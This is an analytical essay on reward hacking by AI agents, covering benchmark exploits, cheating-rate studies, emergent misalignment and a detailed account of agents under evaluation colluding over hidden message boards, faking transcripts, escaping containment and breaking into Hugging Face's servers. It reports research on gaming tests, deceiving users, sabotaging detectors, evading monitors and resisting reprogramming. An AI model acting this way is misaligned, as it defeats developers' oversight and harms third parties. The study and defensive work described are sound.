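The same gap exists when agents build machine-learning models and are judged by a single test score. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark around two ways to raise such a score without improving the model. The agent can change the code that calculates or reports the score, or train the model on the test data.

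### Why training spreads a hack

Sims's creatures fell over because falling scored higher than walking. With pass-or-fail tests, a hacked solution and a legitimate one that pass both earn a reward of 1, so training favours hacking only if hacked solutions pass more often.

Suppose an agent hacks the tests in 1 percent of its runs on hard tasks. Hacked runs pass 95 percent of the time, and honest runs pass 20 percent of the time. A simple training method keeps the runs that passed and trains the agent to imitate them. Each round multiplies the ratio of hacked to honest runs by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. On easy tasks, where honest runs pass 90 percent of the time, the factor is only 1.06.

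| Rounds of training | Runs with a hack, hard tasks | Runs with a hack, easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 52.0% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 96.1% | 1.3% |

On the hard tasks, the share of runs that pass rises from 21 to 92 percent, while the share in which the agent solves the task honestly falls from 20 percent to less than 1 percent. Judged by the pass rate alone, the training appears to be going very well. Real training algorithms are more complicated but push in the same direction. Training can strengthen a hack only if the agent occasionally tries it, so the agent's initial inclinations matter.

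### Common kinds of hack

The stored leap years are an example of special-casing, in which the agent writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The evaluator runs the tests correctly, so special-casing is a specification error, as it was when a sorting program passed GenProg's tests by returning an empty list.

An agent can also alter the checker, for instance by editing the test files or the code that reports their results. This is both an implementation error and reward tampering. In a related hack, the agent's program ends the run early and the evaluator records a pass. This can happen when the evaluator only checks for reported failures, because a program that stops before any test has run produces none.

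Other agents look up the answer. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the fixes already exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that some agents consulted newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. It also found agents using solutions published online to solve security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, though only in three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for its o3. Tests don't distinguish a copied fix from an original one, and in ordinary work a user may be happy with a copied fix.

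Language models often write down what they are about to do, whereas GenProg found its hacks by random mutation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, cited in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. In 72 percent of the hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the exploit, often as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

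### One model, three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers exploited bugs in its scoring code. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so METR concluded that they understood what users wanted. The models it tested that year, including o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now obsolete. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that hacking occurred in every run on certain research-engineering tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

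By June 2026 hacking had become frequent enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements, the 50 percent time horizon. This is an estimate of the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long skilled people take. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counted a model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the evaluation environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

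| How METR scores a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually scores the runs as failures. This may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve some of these tasks without exploits. Scoring them as successes mixes programming skill with skill at finding exploits. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

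METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress when it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to hack eight standard benchmarks, getting high scores without solving any tasks. Buntz reports that it scored 100 percent or very nearly that on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

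The team then automated the audit with BenchJack, a tool described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes its scores, look for flaws and build a working exploit. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to an ordinary model. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them.

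Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. Several involve poor separation between the agent and the evaluator. In SWE-bench, for example, the tests ran in the same container as the agent's code, and the evaluator accepted the results without verifying them. Others include answers that the agent can access, AI judges that follow instructions hidden in a submission, and checks that pass any answer containing a few expected keywords.

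The audit measures only whether exploits exist, so a model may have earned its score without looking for one. But some models do use them. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from fixes in the project's history.

### Measured rates of cheating

To measure how often agents take such opportunities, Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, built tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, protein design and software repair. In nine of the categories, the task implies that the agent should do its own work, but the environment offers a shortcut. An agent cheats if it tries to use the shortcut, but not if it only notices a clue to it. In the software category, for example, the agent must repair a fault from its description, and it cheats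 if it searches for the existing fix. The tenth category instead measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards a user's opinions.

Average rates across all ten categories ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. An agent's rate in one category was a poor predictor of its rate in another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored 0 percent in software repair but 72 percent overall.

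The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a reward-hacking benchmark that covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes cheating as exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. A model's rate is the share of its runs that involve cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0 percent, so a high rate need not persist in a developer's later models.

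Three models appear in the published results of both projects:

| Model | CheatBench, software repair | CheatBench, overall | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% | 50.9% |

Both projects find Claude Opus 5.5 far more honest than the other two, but they rank the other two in opposite orders. A company choosing a coding agent could draw different conclusions from the first column and the last. A low average can also hide a serious problem. An agent that always cheated in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders cannot easily check how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

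The software around a model also affects its rate. Phan and colleagues ran six models in both their developers' agent software and a general-purpose alternative. The average for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 42 to 97 percent with the change. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed, but only because increases in some categories offset decreases in others.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often agents cheat. Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the agent's own work often reduced cheating considerably, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. In a chess task, the original prompt asked the agent to beat the best current chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues instead asked it to demonstrate its chess ability against other players.

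The chess result supports the objection to these benchmarks that an agent may reasonably use a file or program nobody has told it to leave alone. Phan and colleagues reply that people judge plagiarism by unstated expectations, and that an interviewer does not have to list every forbidden act. They also describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 found the location of a colleague's protein designs, wrote that it should not look at them, and opened the file in its next action. Misunderstanding cannot explain that case, but it probably explains some of the others.

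Cheating is easier to identify when coding problems have no honest solution, because any pass must be a hack. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 percent of such problems, and 20 percent when instructed not to. However, an agent may decide that such a task is broken and try to repair it. Phan and colleagues avoided this weakness by making success appear possible.

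More capable agents have more opportunities to cheat. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models, and used fewer of those they found. This resembles the results of Pan and colleagues, whose larger networks exploited flaws that smaller ones missed. But capability alone does not determine how often a model cheats, since some of the most capable models now have the lowest rates.

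### What else a model learns

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, presents evidence that an agent's habit of cheating on tests can spread to its other behaviour. This matters to developers who might otherwise tolerate occasional cheating. The researchers took a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to hack programming tests, in some runs by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products and that they knew could be hacked.

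The model learned to hack, and at about the point where successful hacks passed 2 percent of episodes, its behaviour also began to deteriorate on all six of the researchers' tests of misalignment, meaning goals or conduct at odds with what its developers wanted. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to share its developers' values. Nobody had trained it to do any of these things. In one example, when a user asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that its real aim was to break into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to help people. Such deceptive reasoning appeared in about half of its answers to questions of this kind.

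The researchers also asked the model to help write code for the study, including a tool for detecting reward hacking. It sabotaged the work in 12 percent of attempts, for example by writing a detector that would perform badly.

After ordinary RLHF, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as a coding agent, probably because the RLHF prompts resembled conversations. Anthropic found three remedies that worked better, including stopping the hacking (for instance, by penalising it) and using a wider variety of situations in the safety training.

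In the third remedy, called inoculation prompting, the researchers still rewarded hacks but told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable in these tasks. The model still hacked in more than 99 percent of episodes, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75 to 90 percent lower. Prompts that strictly forbade hacking led to the most misalignment.

The model earned its rewards by hacking in both cases, so the hacks alone cannot explain the difference. According to Anthropic, a model that hacks against instructions learns to associate its own behaviour with dishonesty and sabotage, while a model that has permission to hack does not. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the technique. However, the technique does not make the agent's code work, so users who want working code still need the developer to stop the hacking.

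The study shows that this kind of generalisation can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does. The researchers taught the model about hacks in advance and chose tasks on which the hacks would work. An ordinary training run might include few such tasks, or the model might not discover the hacks.

Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi et al., August 2026) describes a model that was trained in programming environments with known loopholes and learned to exploit them. Exame (2026) reports that in simulated cybersecurity evaluations the model also escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain login credentials. Phan and colleagues report that such agents attacked simulated third parties to get higher rewards, much as agents under evaluation had attacked the real company Hugging Face in July. Exame notes that the researchers designed the study to produce this behaviour,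 so the results do not imply that agents in ordinary use look for ways around their tasks.

### Repairing and hiding the tests

The most direct remedy is to fix the evaluator. Wang and colleagues extended BenchJack into a loop that finds an exploit, patches the benchmark and attacks it again. On four benchmarks, the loop reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and OSWorld had no hackable tasks left within three rounds of patching.

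Wang and colleagues chose these four because their basic designs were sound. Where the agent and the evaluator share an environment, developers may have to rebuild the evaluator rather than patch it. The result also means only that BenchJack could find no more exploits. Others might still turn up, as new attacks did against each improved version of KataGo. Benchmarks should be easier to defend than Go programs, though, because their designers can completely isolate the agent from the evaluator.

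Separating the agent from the evaluator does not remove specification errors. If the agent can see the tests, it can still special-case them by storing the expected answers, even when the evaluator runs on a separate machine. Developers can therefore hold some tests back. For example, if the visible tests check a leap-year function on four years and the hidden tests add 1996 and 2100, storing four answers will no longer earn the reward.

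Held-out tests are less useful for identifying hacks. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily hard-code the answers or edit the tests, and compared several ways of detecting this. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. One likely reason is that an agent can fail held-out tests because of an ordinary bug, so a failure does not show that it cheated.

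Evaluators also have to keep hidden tests secret from the agent. In its intermediate submissions to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. Running an agent's code many times before the final check gives the agent many chances to do this.

### Detectors and penalties

Developers can also look for hacks in the record of what an agent did. Terminal-Wrench is a collection of such records, which researchers made by asking agents to hack and then removing the request. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* reports how well language models can detect these hacks when allowed to wrongly flag 5 percent of honest runs. The models caught 62 percent when they could read the agent's reasoning, with explicit references to hacking removed, and 44 percent when they saw only its actions and the results.

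The paper's alternative to language-model judges is a network with 14 million parameters, which costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much to run. On a cleaned set of test runs that included the agent's reasoning, it caught 83 percent of hacks, against 71 percent for the judges. A version trained on actions alone caught 23 percent. The 83 percent figure may overstate how many hacks the network can catch, because another model had rewritten the agent's messages in the hacked runs to remove references to hacking, but apparently not in the honest ones. The network could have learned to recognise the rewriting.

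A detector that catches 83% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs still raises many false alarms when hacks are rare. If 200 of 10,000 runs contain a hack, it catches 166 and also flags 490 honest runs, so about three quarters of its warnings are wrong. This may be acceptable if a person reviews each warning, but it is a problem if the warnings automatically determine rewards.

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 0 to every flagged run. Honest work on hard tasks, which passed 20 percent of the time in the earlier example, would then earn 0.19 on average because of false alarms. If the detector catches a share q of hacks, hacking earns 0.95 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than 0.19 only if q is above 80 percent. The small network's detection rate is just above that threshold, while the language-model judges' rates are below it.

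Meeting the threshold on average is not enough if some kinds of hack are harder to detect than others. A kind that the detector always misses still earns 0.95, so training makes it more common while suppressing the rest. The detector's measured success rate is then out of date. A larger penalty does not help with hacks the detector misses, and it increases the punishment for honest runs that the detector flags by mistake.

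Agents can also exploit rewards for good conduct. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The agents had also begun to address reviewers not mentioned in their instructions.

An agent's written reasoning is the most informative evidence for detecting cheating, but penalising the agent when a monitor flags its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. OpenAI found this in an experiment covered by Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*. Developers can instead use the monitor to find faulty tasks, and repair or remove them before training continues.

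Testing before release does not reliably catch misbehaviour that models learn in training. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its own audits had not revealed the misalignment behind several cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a security puzzle with no permitted solution. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it could be more concerned by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Developers want low rates of misbehaviour like GPT-6.2 Astra's, but a low rate alone cannot rule out evasion.

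## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents under evaluation

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which uses records that OpenAI let them study to describe what the agents did and why. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Like the coding agents that edited their tests, these agents were trying to get a pass from an automatic scorer, but they attacked another company's computers in the attempt.

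### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives the agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. In the paper that introduced ExploitGym, the scorer checks both the flag and the method, but OpenAI's version checked only the flag. An agent could therefore have passed by submitting a correct flag obtained by any method.

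The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks have no solution that uses the specified vulnerability. Of all the tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by an OpenAI model. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It also gave some agents enough computation to keep going for days.

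### From notes to an attack

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents shared an internal service for installing software. During training in May, some of them discovered they could use it to leave one another notes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet; an OpenAI team notices this and the notes |
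| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload the shared service; OpenAI finds that they had administrator access and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
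| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it starts shutting the evaluation down |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

The main message board began when an agent decided its task was impossible and asked for ideas. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking the target programs, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a language model would go through their transcripts and disqualify them.

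Hundreds of agents therefore worked on making a calculated flag look legitimate. Some tried to alter the target programs, and others tried to fake the record of their actions or find out how the scorer worked. Agents with little computation left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their tasks, sometimes under pressure from other agents. One such experiment involved a program that would keep running after the volunteer had stopped and send information about the scorer to the board.

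The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of those already active on the board. They obtained private data and administrator-level access to some of the company's systems. The attack did not improve their scores, because the check they were trying to get around did not exist.

### Two accounts of the motive

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI's technical report gives the same explanation, based on the agents' actions and written reasoning and on a review of the training runs that produced the models. The agents asked for benchmark material from the first day and later downloaded private files from CyberGym, a similar benchmark, which also supports this explanation.

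Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had a language model label the motives of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The labels are still plausible, because many agents already had their flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them.

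The accounts are closer than they first appear. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, still names the search for solutions as a main cause, but adds that many agents were continuing the attack days after they had found the flag because of what they believed about the scorer. A record of someone else's attempt could contain both a solution and clues about scoring. The search for a way into Hugging Face started when one agent noticed a restricted collection of another model's attempts at CyberGym. Solutions may have attracted some of the first agents, but beliefs about the scorer seem to better explain why hundreds joined later.

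The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and read roughly 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover just over 90 percent of the activity on the board. They could not run the internal model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and what the agents did after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it misled them.

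The two reports also differ on the records. Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, though all were small tests. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators read.

### Reward tampering and its remedies

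Theorists studied agents that interfere with their own scoring well before any system could do much of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Changing a scorer's code would be tampering with the function, and faking the transcript it reads would be tampering with the inputs.

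Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans and can clean 10 rooms a day for five days. It could instead spend the first day changing its reward function to pay 100 points per room. An ordinary reinforcement learner aims for the largest total of

R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + R(s₃; θ₃) + …

where sₖ is the state of the world at step k and θₖ stands for the reward function in force at that step. The robot can influence θₖ, so tampering is worth 4,000 points and honest cleaning only 50. Everitt and co-authors propose that the agent should instead score every future state with the function it has now:

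R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₁) + R(s₃; θ₁) + …

Tampering is then worth 40 points because it wastes a day, so the robot cleans.

This can give the agent a reason to resist its owners. If they plan to reprogram the robot to water plants, rooms will go uncleaned, which is a loss under its current function, so the robot does better by preventing the change. Everitt and co-authors also describe a variant that plans as though its later self will keep following the current function. This variant has no incentive to prevent the change, but its plans may be inconsistent because it ignores what its later self will do.

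The proposed remedy for input tampering is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that covers its camera with a picture of a clean room still believes the room is dirty, so it gains nothing. This works only if the beliefs are accurate and the designers can identify which of them represent a dirty room. Where people's feedback determines the reward, the agent can treat that feedback as evidence about a preference that its actions cannot change. It then has no reason to manipulate people into giving higher ratings.

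These remedies would have been difficult to apply to the ExploitGym agents. They depend on designers being able to choose the formula an agent plans with, but OpenAI's agents were language models whose habits came from training. An agent that wanted to complete the task as instructed would have had no use for a faked transcript, but it is difficult to train such an agent reliably, and changing the planning formula does not solve that problem.

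### Would an advanced agent intervene in its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable agent would probably tamper with its reward, with catastrophic results. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent cannot tell from its experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on what the camera sees. It can test this by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it then receives a reward of 1, the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees, and then using ever more resources to make sure nobody interferes.

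The argument rests on six assumptions, which the incident supports to different degrees.

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment. The ExploitGym agents understood that doing the task and satisfying the scorer were different things. But their main hypothesis about the scorer was wrong, and they did not discover this in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.
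2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result. One agent cancelled an experiment on the scorer because it judged the risk to its own task to be greater than the likely benefit. Others sacrificed their tasks to help the group, which makes sense for an agent that maximises its own reward only if it expects to fail anyway. Some did expect that.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the intended goal. The incident is a poor test of this, because the agents had written instructions and did not have to infer their goal from rewards. They knew what OpenAI wanted, and most went after a passing score regardless. A few held back: one refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to ask a dataset's owner for access by email, using login details found in a hacked system.
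4. Experiments that tell the two hypotheses apart are cheap. Here they were expensive. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not learn its own result, and several experiments crashed the agents that tried them. The message board partly made up for this by letting other agents learn from a failed run.
5. If nothing in principle prevents an intervention, an agent with enough possible actions can probably carry it out. The agents got much further than OpenAI had thought possible. By 13 July, however, they still had no general way to fool the scorer they imagined.
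6. An advanced agent can defeat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible. Hugging Face and OpenAI did stop these agents, and Wijk and colleagues found few signs that the agents tried to hide from people. Cohen and co-authors have much more capable agents in mind, so this does not refute them.

The incident therefore supports the prediction that capable agents may target the scoring process, but gives much less support to the proposed mechanism, in which agents learn by experiment that only the signal matters. These agents already had habits from training and did not learn this by experiment. It is also disputed whether trained agents pursue reward at all.

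OpenAI's review of that training describes how such habits could have formed. In one case, an agent had to reproduce a software library that it could test but not read. It broke into the environment where the library was stored, copied the code and received a high reward. During one of the training runs behind the internal model, agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as training went on. Reinforcement of past successes can explain this even if no agent reasoned about the difference between a box and a camera.

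### Why access helps with many objectives

The last stage of Cohen and co-authors' argument, in which the agent gathers resources to protect its reward, relies on an older idea developed by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for many goals, so agents with quite different goals may all try to acquire them.

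Suppose an agent must choose between a door that leads to one outcome and a door that leads to a choice of three. If an objective assigns each outcome a random value between 0 and 1, the best outcome is behind the second door for three quarters of objectives. If the effort or risk of opening that door reduces the value of everything behind it by 0.25, the second door is better for only about half of objectives, and if the reduction is 0.5, for only 27 percent. The argument is therefore strongest when access is easy to get.

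Turner and co-authors (2021) proved a more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. The theorem concerns optimal policies, so it does not show that a trained network will behave this way.

OpenAI found that some ExploitGym agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Of the 100 agents in the motive study, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them. But instrumental convergence is about what would actually serve an objective, and here the extra access was worthless. The agents may simply have learned in training that probing nearby systems often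 helps, and agents with that habit would seek access even when a careful planner would see no reason to.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues much more broadly that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because data, model size and computation are limited, and that developers cannot fully express what they want as an objective. Unless they can describe the resulting gaps mathematically, they cannot tell which are harmless and which cause a collapse under strong optimisation, or predict where the collapse will begin. The paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation and are liable to lose control irreversibly without one.

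The earlier steps are more convincing than the last one. Boats that circle a lagoon and glue that does not stick are failures of optimisation, but nobody lost control of anything important. A failure leads to loss of control only if the system also has a reason to gain power or resist correction, and the ability to succeed. Instrumental convergence may provide the reason, but it does not provide the ability. The paper's first premise also weakens its conclusion a little, since a model that imperfectly satisfies its objective may not pursue it ruthlessly. Developers can sometimes estimate where a decline will begin, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models of different sizes, although they needed a gold evaluator.

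The Hugging Face incident shows that a failure that starts with a score can go on to affect other people's property. OpenAI also temporarily lost control of part of its own research systems. It regained control, so the incident is evidence only for an early step towards irreversible loss of control.

### Poor containment or rogue agents?

Many people described the agents as "rogue". The programmer Simon Willison used a milder phrase in his title, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, OpenAI gave persistent hacking agents impossible tasks, removed their safeguards and failed to contain them, and the agents did roughly what anyone should have expected.

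OpenAI's own timeline gives this view a good deal of support. Its staff saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and its responders let an ExploitGym run continue after the alert on 27 June. They then restarted the evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings, while IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. The test conditions also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

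The agents' reasoning was mostly about passing a test, so "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they had turned against people or wanted freedom. But calling the attack "accidental" leaves out that agents often wrote that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, yet they rarely stopped. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did alert one. A user who gave such an agent a difficult task would have little reason to trust it to stop at limits it understood.

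Better containment would probably have prevented the attack without changing what the agents were willing to do. OpenAI similarly considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July. It also removed the shared service from the research environment where the agents had run. Agents doing high-risk work must now run inside virtual machines, with separate controls on what they can reach from the machine and from the wider network. OpenAI is using its own models to look for weaknesses in these defences.

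OpenAI extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. OpenAI expects staff responding to a severe alert to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

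The changes to training address the objective more directly. OpenAI is expanding its use of reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour during reinforcement learning, and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. It is also training models to be more honest about their actions and warier of messages from unverified agents. These measures add new learned evaluators to the objective, and agents may learn to exploit those too. OpenAI also acknowledges that it cannot easily ensure that every task in training runs of this size has a legitimate solution.

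## A thought experiment: the planner told to maximise diamonds

In 2022 Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, two AI safety researchers, argued that for one kind of agent no improvement to the score would be enough. Their example is an AI system whose designers want it to make as many diamonds as possible. Diamonds suit the thought experiment because they are easy to define, as carbon atoms in a particular lattice. If the system still goes wrong, the reason can't be that the designers had trouble saying what they wanted.

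### An actor and an evaluator

The system has two parts. An actor proposes plans, and an evaluator, which Turner and Baker call a grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The designers have to build a good enough evaluator and then train the actor to look for plans that it rates highly. If the training succeeds completely, the actor chooses

argmax Evaluator(p), over all plans p

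and wants nothing else. Turner and Baker call this agent a grader-optimiser. It has no preference between a plan that would produce a million diamonds and a plan that would produce none but that the evaluator mistakenly rates at a million. If a third plan produces no diamonds and the evaluator rates it at a billion, the agent prefers that one to both.

This is different from reward tampering. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get past a scorer running on a computer. The evaluator in the thought experiment can be a formula that the agent itself applies to its plans, so locking the agent out of a server would not help. Everitt and co-authors proposed to remedy tampering by having the agent judge every future by its present reward function. That would not help either, because the diamond planner already does this and its present function contains the errors.

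### Why a larger choice of plans makes errors decisive

Suppose the actor has ten options at each step, and the evaluator scores all plans accurately except a random one in a billion, which it scores absurdly high.

| Steps in the plan | Possible plans | Misjudged plans, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 8 | 100 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 9 | 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
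| 10 | 10 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

An actor that searches every plan will choose one that the evaluator misjudges if there is one. The evaluator is therefore almost perfectly safe for five-step plans but almost useless for ten-step ones. Making it a hundred times more accurate lets the designers safely extend plans by only two steps.

Turner and Baker have in mind rare, enormous errors like those in the table. The textbook remedy for the optimiser's curse may not help much against these. Turner explains in a follow-up essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, that the remedy relies on a prior and on estimates of how noisy each score is. If those contain large flaws, a wide enough search will probably find them too.

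The table assumes that misjudged plans do not become rarer as plans get longer. Turner thinks misjudged plans are a worse problem in open-ended settings than in closed ones, because more can happen there. A video game position that manipulates the person judging it is probably much harder to construct than a real situation that plays on that person's insecurities. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepted that a plan could fool the agent's internal evaluator, but saw no link between how easily this happens and how open-ended the domain is.

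### Why Turner and Baker expect every evaluator to fail

Turner and Baker went through several evaluators and described a plan that would defeat each.

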